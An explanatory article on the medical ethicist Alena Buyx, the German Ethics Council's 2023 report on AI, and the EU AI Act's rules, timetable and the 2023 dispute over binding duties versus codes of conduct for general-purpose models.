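# Alena Buyx on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and the governance of AI developers

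## Background: Alena Buyx, the German Ethics Council and the EU AI Act

Alena Buyx is a German physician and medical ethicist. From 2020 to 2024 she chaired the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent body that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions. During that time the European Union negotiated and passed the EU AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses. The Ethics Council published a report on AI in March 2023. Buyx has commented on AI regulation both as chair and, since leaving the Council, in her own name. Her statements as chair were not always positions the Council had adopted, and the Act was still a draft when she discussed it in 2023.

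### Buyx's offices

Buyx, who came to technology policy through medicine, is Professor of Ethics in Medicine and Health Technologies at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and directs its Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine. According to TUM, she is medically qualified, holds degrees in philosophy and sociology, and previously worked for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. TUM's *Academic Career and Research Areas* also lists her membership of a World Health Organization committee on the governance of human genome editing from 2019 to 2021.

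Buyx joined the Ethics Council in 2016. The German Ethics Council's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2020) dates the start of the Council's new composition, with Buyx as chair, to 28 May 2020. The next day, TUM (2020) announced her election and gave 2024 as the end of her term. By then she had served eight years, the legal maximum. The German Ethics Council (2024) named the members for the following term, who took office on 10 October 2024, and Buyx was not among them. The members then elected the lawyer Helmut Frister as chair, according to the German Ethics Council's *Helmut Frister neuer Vorsitzender des Deutschen Ethikrates* (2024).

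Buyx has belonged to the federal government's Expert Council on Health and Resilience, which is separate from the Ethics Council, since April 2024, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Alena Buyx*. On her Mastodon profile, she describes herself as a presenter of *Nano*, a science programme on the public television channel 3sat. Anything she has said about AI since leaving the Ethics Council is her own view and does not represent the Ethics Council.

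### What the Ethics Council can and cannot do

The Ethics Council's legal basis is a federal statute, the Ethics Council Act of 16 July 2007, which the German Ethics Council (2007) publishes in English translation. The statute provides for twenty-six members from science, medicine, theology, philosophy, law and other fields. The President of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, appoints half on the proposal of the Bundestag and half on that of the federal government. Members may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government. They may serve up to two four-year terms.

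Council members take instructions from nobody, but their selection is political. In June 2024 the Bundestag voted down the nominee of the far-right AfD, and the next Council started work with twenty-five members instead of twenty-six.

The Council mostly picks its own subjects. The Bundestag and the government may also request an opinion, but they seldom have. The Council counts three government requests in its description of its work. Small working groups write the drafts, and the full membership then debates and adopts them. Members who disagree can publish their dissent in the same document. The chair runs the meetings, prepares the agenda and represents the Council in public, but cannot adopt an opinion alone. A 2023 interview with Buyx is therefore evidence of the Council's position only where it matches a text the members had adopted.

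The Council must send each opinion to the Bundestag and the government "for their information" before publishing it, but neither has to respond or follow the advice. The statute gives the Council no power to demand documents from a company or inspect a product. It can commission expert reports and invite guests, who are free to decline.

Two further limits matter for AI. First, the statute directs the Ethics Council to research and development "in particular" in the life sciences. This wording leaves room for AI, but the statute does not mention it, and the legislature did not have it in mind in 2007. Second, the Ethics Council's formal addressees are in Berlin, while the AI Act was made in Brussels. Germany's government has one of twenty-seven seats in the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers vote on laws. The Ethics Council could influence the Act only by persuading people,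 whether German ministers or the wider public. Informing the public is one of its statutory duties, so giving interviews about AI is part of the chair's job.

### How the AI Act sorts AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, unlike the Ethics Council's opinions, and applies directly in every member state. It regulates most AI systems according to their use, not their technique. Software that infers people's emotions from their faces or voices, for example, is banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, and is treated as high-risk in most other settings.

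The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the indiscriminate scraping of online images to build face-recognition databases. A call centre, for example, may not rate employees using software that guesses their moods from their voices. The ninth prohibition, which lawmakers added in 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps, or child sexual abuse material.

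The Act allows high-risk uses under certain conditions. An everyday example is software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, will have to assess and reduce the risks, use data good enough to minimise discriminatory results, log what the system does and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer who uses the software also has duties, including human oversight. Exam scoring and credit scoring are also high-risk uses.

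The Act also sets lighter duties on transparency. A shop's customer-service chatbot has to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to label it. The Act adds no rules for systems below that level, such as spam filters. The Commission places the great majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in this last group.

This scheme works when someone can name the use in advance, which is hard with a model that can draft a letter, write software and summarise a medical file. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. In the debates of 2023, these were usually called "foundation models". A familiar example is the language model behind a popular chatbot, since a travel agency and a hospital can both build services on it. The legal definition, in the European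 Commission's *Article 3*, excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further obligations because their models may carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm. Under the legal definition, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products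 that others build on it.

The category is defined by comparison with the most advanced models at any given time, so it changes as the technology does. A model also counts as presenting systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The amount of computing is a rough indicator of what a model can do, but a company can measure it before the model is finished.

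Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over AI. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little or no human direction, but the Commission holds that the existing definitions cover them.

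The Act is less clear about how far these duties apply before a company releases a model. The definition excludes models still in research. But a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it must also assess risks that arise during development. A company that uses a powerful model only internally could argue that most of the duties do not yet apply to it, and a regulator could argue that they do.

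### The timetable and the 2026 postponement

Lawmakers took three years to pass the Act, going by the dates in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. It takes effect in stages, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the last one for August 2028.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2022 | The Council of the EU adopts its negotiating position |
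| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council of the EU reach political agreement |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council of the EU formally adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
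| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin; transparency duties apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, as set in the 2024 version of the Act, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied.

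The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and testing bodies meant to check companies' compliance. Lawmakers concluded that the burden on companies was heavier than expected, and maintained that the changes would not reduce protection. That may be true of the content of the rules, but it is harder to accept for the period of the delay. In December 2026, a job applicant rejected by CV-sorting software still cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules, only on older law such as data protection and anti-discrimination rules.

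The parts of the Act took effect in a slightly odd order, given its history. The 2021 proposal covered uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added these rules later, and the Commission can already enforce them, while the high-risk rules central to the original proposal are still a year or more away.

### Self-regulation, binding law and supervised codes

Self-regulation means rules that companies write and enforce for themselves, with no public authority able to compel compliance or punish violations. Suppose an AI company promises to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that does too well. The company chooses the test, reads the results and decides what counts as too well, and it can later rewrite the promise. The risk of losing customers or staff can still deter the company from breaking its promise.

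The EU AI Act is binding law, and an outside authority can enforce it. For general-purpose models, that authority is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers that include requesting information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, and requiring the provider to reduce a risk. The AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, so it sets the maximum fine for the largest developers.

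Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. It still prefers these talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Day to day this can look much like cooperation between equals, but unlike under self-regulation, the companies know that the Office may use those powers if the talks fail.

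The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025, gives practical guidance on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it differs from self-regulation because the duties behind it come from the Act and bind signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies, while other providers have to show it by other means. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. The Commission may also approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU.

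The AI Pact, another voluntary scheme, is closer to self-regulation even though it is run by the Commission, which invites companies to pledge to meet the Act's main obligations before they have to. Until an obligation applies, a company that drops its pledge to meet it does not break the law.

One of the last disputes before the political agreement of December 2023 was whether general-purpose models should be subject to any binding rules, or only to codes that their developers would apply to themselves.

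## March 2023: the Ethics Council's report and its advice to lawmakers

On 20 March 2023, the Ethics Council presented its report on AI, *Mensch und Maschine*. Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, had asked the Council in October 2020 for an opinion on the ethics of the relationship between people and machines. The report examines four fields: medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. The official English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), contains 49 recommendations. Most are about how hospitals, schools and public authorities should use AI. Those about regulating companies mainly concern social media.

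### What Buyx told the press

Buyx shared the press conference with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a vice-chair of the Council, and Judith Simon, who led the working group. In her prepared statement (*Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*), Buyx (2023) said the overall result was that AI must widen, not narrow, people's flourishing, authorship and room for action. She then gave a shorter rule, which newspapers picked up: "KI darf den Menschen nicht ersetzen". In its English press release, the German Ethics Council (2023) translated this as "AI must not be used to replace people."

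Taken literally, the rule would forbid much that the Council allows. Nida-Rümelin accepted in his statement that day that AI tools can replace teachers for vocabulary practice or arithmetic. The text the members adopted rules out only the complete replacement of people, and only in activities that cannot achieve their purpose without a personal encounter. Buyx warned that the rules sounded simple but were far from trivial, because one has to look closely at how much of a task the machine takes over and whom this affects.

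In medicine, Buyx opposed replacing doctors completely with AI, even where staff are already short, because doing so would endanger patients. She also wanted AI applications that demonstrably outperform conventional treatment to reach all the patients concerned. The Star's *German Ethics Council* (2023) reported a call for "strict limits" on AI, but that phrase is not in the prepared statements, and "conditions" would have been more accurate.

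### From authorship to responsibility

The Council uses "human authorship" to mean that people originate their actions and are answerable for them. It counts behaviour as an action only if somebody intends it, directs it at a purpose and controls it. People can act in this sense because they can weigh reasons and follow principles they have set themselves. On this view, a machine does not act, even though it may change a great deal in the world, because it intends none of those changes.

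Only someone who can act in this sense can be morally responsible. Responsibility for an AI system's results therefore lies with people, such as those who developed it, bought it or relied on its output. The Council also recognises institutional responsibility, so a hospital or a company may have to answer for the results.

Machines still affect what people are able to do. A second reading of a scan may help a doctor find a tumour earlier, which widens her authorship. If she stops reading scans herself, she may lose the skill, and her authorship shrinks. What helps one person can also disadvantage another. Some of these changes are unintended, because people often trust a computer's result more readily than a human judgement. Because of this tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, software brought in to advise can end up determining the decision in practice.

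The Council concludes that AI should support decisions without taking them over. It wants every technical process to end with a person who has the power to decide and is "both capable of and obligated to assume responsibility for that decision". Otherwise responsibility spreads across so many people that nobody really holds it.

The Council only partly addresses a gap in this argument. Even if only people can be responsible, it does not follow that somebody is responsible for every harm, because harm can result from many small and fairly reasonable decisions. The Council concedes that it is often hard to determine who bears how much responsibility, and says that the division of responsibility among several parties needs proper design. Roles have to be assigned in advance, and regulation is needed because a company left to assign them alone will probably give the awkward ones to somebody else.

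The first step, that machines cannot act, is the most contested. Buyx was blunter about it than the adopted text. She asked whether machine intelligence equal to human intelligence is possible and whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense, and her short answer to both was no. The text limits some claims to the AI systems that exist "to date, at least", and calls personhood for machines inappropriate now and in the foreseeable future.

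Functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays rather than by what it is made of, would reject Buyx's answer. The Council replies that human reason depends on a living body and a social world, and that outward behaviour does not reveal whether anyone is feeling anything. It also cites the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding the language. There are well-known objections to these arguments, and the Council treats the matter as more settled than it is. Better AI performance would not settle it either, because the Council defines "strong" AI by mental states, insight and emotions, which even a perfect simulation of human thinking might lack.

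The advice to lawmakers does not depend on this premise. Someone who believes a future machine could have intentions can still insist that a hospital must not answer a patient's complaint by blaming its software, because the software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

### An example: software that assesses job seekers

One of the Council's examples is AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts job seekers' chances of returning to work. Critics objected that it served a restrictive budget policy instead of the needs of the individual.

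Suppose a caseworker uses software of this kind, and it gives a job seeker a low score. The score may correct the caseworker's hunches, which can be unfair too. In the Council's terms, this widens the caseworker's authorship. But if he accepts the score unchecked and refuses her a training place, he no longer really makes the decision, and she misses an opportunity, perhaps because of a pattern in old data that has little to do with her.

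The Council divides responsibility into five questions: who is responsible, for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm? Without the software, the answers are fairly clear. The caseworker is responsible for the refusal, to the job seeker, before his superiors or a court, under social law. With the software, it is less clear who is responsible, because the caseworker relied on the score, the agency bought the system, and the supplier trained it on the data it had.

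Several of the recommendations on public administration would help here. Authorities would have to set binding, public quality criteria for their software, such as accuracy and bias, and look critically at how they buy it. People affected by a decision would keep effective rights to inspect and contest it. The more heavily a decision affects someone's legal position, the more attention officials would have to pay to the individual case. An agency could introduce some of these measures by internal instruction, but a job seeker who wants to enforce a right in court generally needs a law to rely on.

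Simon explained why individual assessment matters even when the software is good. If a program correctly gives a 99 percent probability that a person will commit a crime, nobody can know whether that person is the one in a hundred who will not.

The Council's most interesting idea against automation bias is to reverse the duty to give reasons. If caseworkers have to explain only why they departed from the software's recommendation, following it is easier. Under the reversed rule, they would have to justify following it. This would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save, and a caseworker with a full waiting room might paste in the same sentence each time. The Council recommends only that someone examine the idea, and its argument supports little more than that.

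### The recommendations on platforms

In her opening statement, Buyx said the Council was worried about what algorithmic selection of information on digital platforms and social media means for democratic legitimacy. She left the details to Nida-Rümelin, who asked whether society wants to leave such important decisions to private commercial companies.

The Council begins its analysis with advertising, which funds most platforms. These companies therefore earn more when users stay longer and when the platforms know more about them. Algorithms that select content on this basis help sensational and upsetting posts spread, including false reports and hate speech. The Council admits that the evidence on the size of these effects is partly unclear or contradictory, but it still wants rules because the processes at stake are basic to democracy.

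The Council's clearest statement on self-regulation is in the first of its ten recommendations on public communication, where it writes that "purely voluntary efforts by private actors" are "not sufficient". It singles out non-binding reviews by "self-appointed supervisory bodies". The original wording in the German summary, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), refers more precisely to supervisory bodies whose members the companies choose themselves. This is a position of the Council as a body, and it concerns social media. The reasoning could also apply to a developer that tests its own AI models, but the Council did not apply it there.

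| Subject | What the Council wanted | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and moderating content | Clear legal duties to explain how platforms rank, restrict and delete posts, with outside checks | Legislators |
| Research | Access to platform data that companies cannot refuse with "blanket references to trade or business secrets" | Legislators |
| Advertising and data trading | Better legal protection against invasive use of personal data, and more research into its effects | Legislators and researchers |
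| Market power | Duties on companies with near-monopoly power to protect pluralism and minorities and prevent discrimination | Legislators |
| Choice for users | Content without personalised selection, and an option to see opposing views | Platforms could do this voluntarily; making it compulsory needs a law |
| Careless sharing | Prompts such as asking whether the user has read an article before sharing it | Platforms could do this voluntarily |
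| Public alternative | A European communications infrastructure without commercial aims, perhaps under a public foundation | Governments and legislators, who would have to found and fund it |

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already contained rules on transparency and on researchers' access to data, but the Council considered both too weak. Because the Act is EU law, the Bundestag could act on several of these demands only indirectly.

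The demand for data access is also weaker than it looks. The Council objects to "blanket" refusals, which leaves specific ones possible, and another recommendation requires disclosure rules to respect security, privacy, intellectual property and trade secrets. Platforms could use these protections to justify withholding data. How much they could withhold would depend largely on who decides whether a particular secret is genuine, which the recommendation does not specify.

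The Council is not quite consistent about the public alternative. In its recommendations on communication, it says only that "consideration should be given" to one, but in those that apply to all four fields, it finds "a pressing need" for independent public platforms. Neither version deals with the practical difficulty that people use a network because their friends and customers are already on it. The interoperability the Council calls for, which would let users switch easily between systems, would help somewhat. The proposed foundation is meant to keep a publicly funded platform from coming under the control of the state.

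### The draft AI Act in the report

The EU AI Act plays a very small part in the Council's advice. The English summary mentions the draft Act once, alongside the EU's data protection law, as an example of rules that reach across borders. In the next paragraph, the Council explains that it "does not focus on the legal landscape" and turns to philosophical questions instead. The full report, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), has a section on guidelines and regulation in its technical background chapter, more than a hundred pages before the first set of recommendations. None of the 49 recommendations mentions the draft Act.

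Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon did not mention it in their prepared statements either. This is a little surprising, because the Commission's proposal was controversial and the European Parliament had yet to make its extensive changes, as *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen?* from the civil-liberties organisation Humanistische Union recounts.

The Council's report and the draft AI Act overlap. The Council recommended stricter requirements against discrimination the more deeply a system intervenes in people's lives and the harder it is to avoid, which resembles the Act's stricter duties for riskier uses. It also recommended well-equipped supervisory institutions and binding transparency standards. These recommendations could be used to argue for the Act, but in them the Council did not endorse the draft, criticise its categories or propose amendments.

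The report also offers little advice on general-purpose AI models, which became the hardest subject in the negotiations later that year. None of its recommendations is specifically about the developers of these models. The closest is a recommendation to consider long-term effects and possible misuse early when a technology will have a wide impact. This applies well enough to large language models, but it does not specify what legislators should require developers to test, report or pay for.

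### An ethics body next to a legislator

The Bundestag had set up its own study commission on AI in the same parliamentary term, but its President wanted the German Ethics Council to provide a more fundamental basis for the political and public debate, according to the page of the Council's *Humans and Machines* working group. At the press conference, Buyx said the Council had worked out the philosophical foundations and a way of assessing AI, then tested that method on many concrete cases over 300 pages. She said the Council had taken up the subject because AI now reaches nearly everyone, whether they know it or not. She did not ask for a particular law in her statement.

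An ethics body can show lawmakers that a question they thought was technical is theirs to decide. For example, the Council points out that software cannot always meet different standards of fairness at the same time, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose software is used to predict long-term unemployment in two groups of 1,000 job seekers. In group A, 500 people will remain unemployed for a long time; in group B, 200 will. The software flags 500 people in A, 400 of them correctly, and 200 in B, 160 of them correctly. In both groups, it finds 80 percent of the long-term unemployed, and 80 percent of its flags are right. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally. However, it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in A who would have found work, or 20 percent, compared with 40 of 800 in B, or 5 percent, so the risk of a wrong flag for such people is four times as high in A.

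Equalising that last figure would make at least one of the others unequal, unless the software became perfect or the groups became alike. Programmers cannot calculate which standard should take priority. The Council says such choices "must not be left to the people developing the software" and wants procedures for society to settle them democratically and revisit them.

For the same reason, the Council should not decide either. Its members considered it indefensible to analyse pupils' attention and emotions by audio or video with the technology of the time, but they disagreed about future use. Some would allow it if it demonstrably improved learning without unacceptable effects on privacy and autonomy, while others wanted it banned in schools. The AI Act later banned inferring emotions in schools. The Council can hardly take credit for that ban, since its members were divided, but it had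 set out the disagreement that lawmakers had to resolve.

The Council is unelected, but this is less of a concern because its opinions bind no one and parliament's own President had asked for this one. Some concern remains, because a politician can present a contested moral view as the finding of experts. Publishing the members' disagreements makes this harder, as does the Council's description of its general recommendations as an "impetus for a wider debate".

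It is fairer to complain that the report was slow. Almost two and a half years passed between Schäuble's request and publication, and ChatGPT appeared only four months before publication. The Council wrote in its annual report, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), that the timing could not have been better. The timing was good for public attention but less good for the content, because the report covered the uses of AI in four fields just as lawmakers were starting to worry about models with no fixed use. The Council can defend itself by saying that its questions about responsibility still apply when new products appear. It also has quicker formats, such as an online event on ChatGPT in the classroom in late 2023, which drew more than 1,000 viewers.

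Finally, companies and governments can use ethics advice as a substitute for law, which critics call "ethics washing". A company appoints a board, or a government commissions a report, and difficult legislation is postponed. The Council counters companies that try this by rejecting purely voluntary arrangements on social media. Its report is a weaker safeguard against governments, because many of the recommendations ask for careful weighing without saying what should follow. For example, an interior minister could cite the recommendation on crime-prediction software in support of almost any system the police wanted to buy, since it asks for a broad public debate and for the risks to privacy and of discrimination to be balanced against better protection from crime.

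## 2023 to 2024: Buyx on regulation while the AI Act was negotiated and passed

After the press conference, Buyx briefed politicians on the report. Almost all the parliamentary groups in the Bundestag asked for a briefing, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report. Between March and September 2023, she spoke twice each to the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats, and once each to the Greens and the Left Party. Two of these parties were in government, so she had access to people with a say in Germany's position on the AI Act. The annual report gives the dates of the meetings but doesn't record what, if anything, she told the groups about the draft Act.

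Her other appearances in these two years were mostly on television and at public lectures. Much of what she said is available only in other people's summaries, some of them translated, so the exact wording of these summaries is weaker evidence than her prepared statement of March 2023.

| Date | Occasion | Stage of the AI Act | What she asked for, and of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2023 | n-tv and ZDF television | Draft | Red lines for AI, which politicians and society should demand of large companies |
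| November 2023 | RBB television | Final negotiations | No demand on record |
| May 2024 | re:publica conference, Berlin | Adopted, not yet in force | No demand on record |
| July 2024 | Public lecture, Heilbronn | Adopted, not yet in force | Transparency, labelling and global minimum standards; the audience should press for them |
| October 2024 | Medical congress, Bonn | In force, but no duties apply yet | Doctors should help develop medical AI |
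| October 2024 | ConSozial trade fair, Nuremberg | In force, but no duties apply yet | AI should stay out of the core of nursing |

Buyx clearly favoured regulating AI, but there is no known record of her judging the AI Act as a whole or saying whether Europe was right to legislate first.

### The pause letter and the "red lines"

On 22 March 2023, two days after the Council's press conference, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. The institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. Under the plan quoted in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (Spies, 2023), the companies and independent experts would use those months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. On 30 May, the Center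 for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a short statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear weapons.

There is no known statement by Buyx for or against the pause. Urs Gasser, a professor at her university, rejected it within two weeks, but his view is not evidence of hers. In an interview with TUM (2023), he agreed that probably nobody knew how to make extremely powerful systems reliably harmless, but he thought a pause would not help and that nobody could enforce it worldwide.

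Buyx responded to the developers' warnings on n-tv and on ZDF's political programme *Berlin direkt*. The Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine summarised these appearances in *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*, which is undated. The summary mentions a recent warning from "the CEO of ChatGPT". This fits the statement of 30 May, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it but not the March letter.

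She took the warnings as a wake-up call about challenges that already existed. She reminded viewers that AI was already subject to law and that new rules were on the way. Above all, she wanted everyone involved to agree on red lines. Her examples were that AI should not replace people and that changes in the labour market need foresight. She also wanted society to contain dangerous applications and increasingly powerful misinformation. She said politicians and the public would have to demand this of the industry's major players.

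She left open whether they should set red lines by law or by agreement. The AI Act backs its prohibitions with fines, whereas a company that sets a red line in a pledge can change it later. Some of her examples would be too vague to work as law. An inspector could not tell from the sentence "AI should not replace people", for example, whether a hospital may let software sort its emergency patients at night.

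Her reassurance about existing law was correct but limited. In mid-2023, data protection and anti-discrimination law already covered many uses of AI. Neither required developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, and the AI Act's duties on such models would not take effect for another two years. The summary does not mention the companies' own safety promises.

### The dispute over codes of conduct

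In November 2023, the central question became whether to rely on law or on pledges. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, while Germany, France and Italy wanted codes of conduct.

The three governments worried that duties on the models themselves might hold back innovation and European start-ups such as Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris, which were competing with far richer American companies. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich who was not speaking for the governments, explained the technical side of this worry at Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). He argued that generative AI is an enabling technology, which people want for what they can build on it. Restricting a model therefore restricts many uses, both welcome and unwelcome, so he thought it better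 to concentrate on the uses. He also feared that large companies would cope with vague rules while small ones would find them too risky, which would protect the companies already in the lead.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, argued against codes of conduct at an earlier briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), held on 7 December while the negotiators were still in session. He said that a company that tires of a voluntary code can leave it, as Elon Musk's Twitter had done, and the authorities then have no hold over the company. Twitter had left the EU's code against disinformation that spring.

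Hacker did not think the start-ups needed protection from the law either. He said anyone who wants to compete at the top level has to follow its rules. He cited a calculation by the Future Society, a think tank, that a top model costs about €60 million to develop and that complying with rules like those Parliament proposed would cost about 1 percent of that, or roughly €600,000. He thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could manage this because the proposed rules mostly required what good companies already did, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

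The 1 percent figure is convincing for the largest models but less so for small ones. The same compliance cost would be 20 percent of the development cost of a €3 million model. The Act largely avoids this problem by reserving its heavier duties for the most capable models. Hacker's point about leaving a code is stronger. It also counters the objection that companies test their models anyway, because a company that tests voluntarily can stop when a competitor is about to release first.

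Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing, rejected the argument that foundation models have too many uses for anyone to foresee the risks. She said that if this were true, the models would be high-risk by definition. She compared a faulty model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and said it makes little sense to force every household to fit a filter and leave the spring alone. She still wanted rules for both the models and the products built on them. Her comparison is a good reply to Ommer's preference for regulating uses, at least for faults that a developer can correct once and that hundreds of customers would otherwise each have to find.

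Wachter was less impressed by the binding rules than Hacker was. She pointed out that developers would mostly certify their own compliance, using standards written mainly by industry, so she wanted citizens to have a right to complain. An authority can still step in when a developer's self-assessment is wrong.

The governments lost on the main point, because the agreement of 9 December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most capable. Codes remained, but only as a way of working out the details of legal duties. In January 2024, Hacker told Science Media Center Germany that the three countries' "fundamental opposition" had very probably failed.

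The negotiators also had to decide which models the stricter duties should cover. Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks, had first proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Hacker wanted 10²⁴, because he thought Spain's threshold would probably exclude GPT-4 and its rivals. The Act set the threshold at 10²⁵.

On 2 February 2024, Germany's justice ministry announced that the member states had unanimously approved the text, according to a podcast transcript by ZEVEDI (2024), a German centre for responsible digitalisation. Germany, France and Italy had therefore accepted the binding duties they had opposed a few weeks earlier.

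Buyx has no known public position on this dispute, though she may have taken one in a broadcast or discussion that nobody transcribed. On 15 November, during the dispute, she answered questions in the Bundestag's health committee about a different law, on the use of health data. She was also a guest on an RBB television programme that month. In *Our PI Alena Buyx on RBB* (2023), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where she is a principal investigator, lists ChatGPT and deepfakes among the programme's topics, but not regulation.

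The Ethics Council had rejected purely voluntary efforts in March, but only for social media, so this does not establish Buyx's position on foundation models. At a meeting of European ethics councils in Madrid on 27 and 28 November, all participants agreed that AI needed national and international rules. Helmut Frister, later the Council's chair, attended for the German side. The annual report records no discussion there of whether foundation models needed binding duties or codes.

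### The Heilbronn lecture

In July 2024, a few weeks before the AI Act entered into force, Buyx gave a public lecture in Heilbronn. According to the organiser's report on PresseBox, she found the debate about AI "very hysterical", with some people expecting AI to solve climate change and the shortage of skilled workers and others seeing it as the biggest threat to humanity. She called AI "a true dual-use technology, like nuclear power", which makes fantastic things possible but also has destructive potential, and said people therefore have to develop and design it responsibly.

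Buyx's comparison with nuclear power is better than one with the atomic bomb, which Ommer had discussed in January. He said a bomb is easy to judge because it has only one purpose, whereas generative AI has many. But Buyx's comparison is less helpful as a guide to regulation. A power station stands in one place, runs on fuel that governments can track and needs a licence before it starts, while anyone who has a model's files can copy them. If followed through, the comparison would also imply licences and international inspectors, which is far more than she asked for. Nuclear power is also an awkward example because Germany had closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, and Buyx dismissed bans as absolute nonsense in the same lecture.

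Her example of dual use came from drug development. She said that calculations that used to take years now take six hours, but that the same algorithm can develop "40,000 toxic bioweapons" in that time. This overstates the danger, because such software only proposes molecules, which somebody still has to make and turn into a weapon. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Chance wahrnehmen* (Gerst, 2024) reported that she made a similar claim about AlphaFold in Bonn that October. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which may help someone with bad intentions, but developing a weapon takes much more than that. Specialised programs like these are also unlikely to count as general-purpose models, so the Act's duties on chemical and biological risks would probably not apply to them.

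Buyx then asked the audience whether AI can become conscious, surpass human intelligence or act with moral responsibility. She said the Ethics Council had unanimously answered no to all three questions. "They will remain machines," she added, because human intelligence is more than data processing and is "embodied, emotional and takes place live".

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2026 AI systems proved major open conjectures. These results bear on whether AI can surpass human intelligence, but not on consciousness or moral responsibility. If intelligence means solving hard problems, the Council's answer of "no" is now wrong for parts of mathematics. But Buyx thinks intelligence includes a body and emotions, and under that definition a proof cannot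 refute the Council's answer. She had already partly conceded the point in Bonn, where she said that AI had long since overtaken people in analysis but was still far behind in social intelligence.

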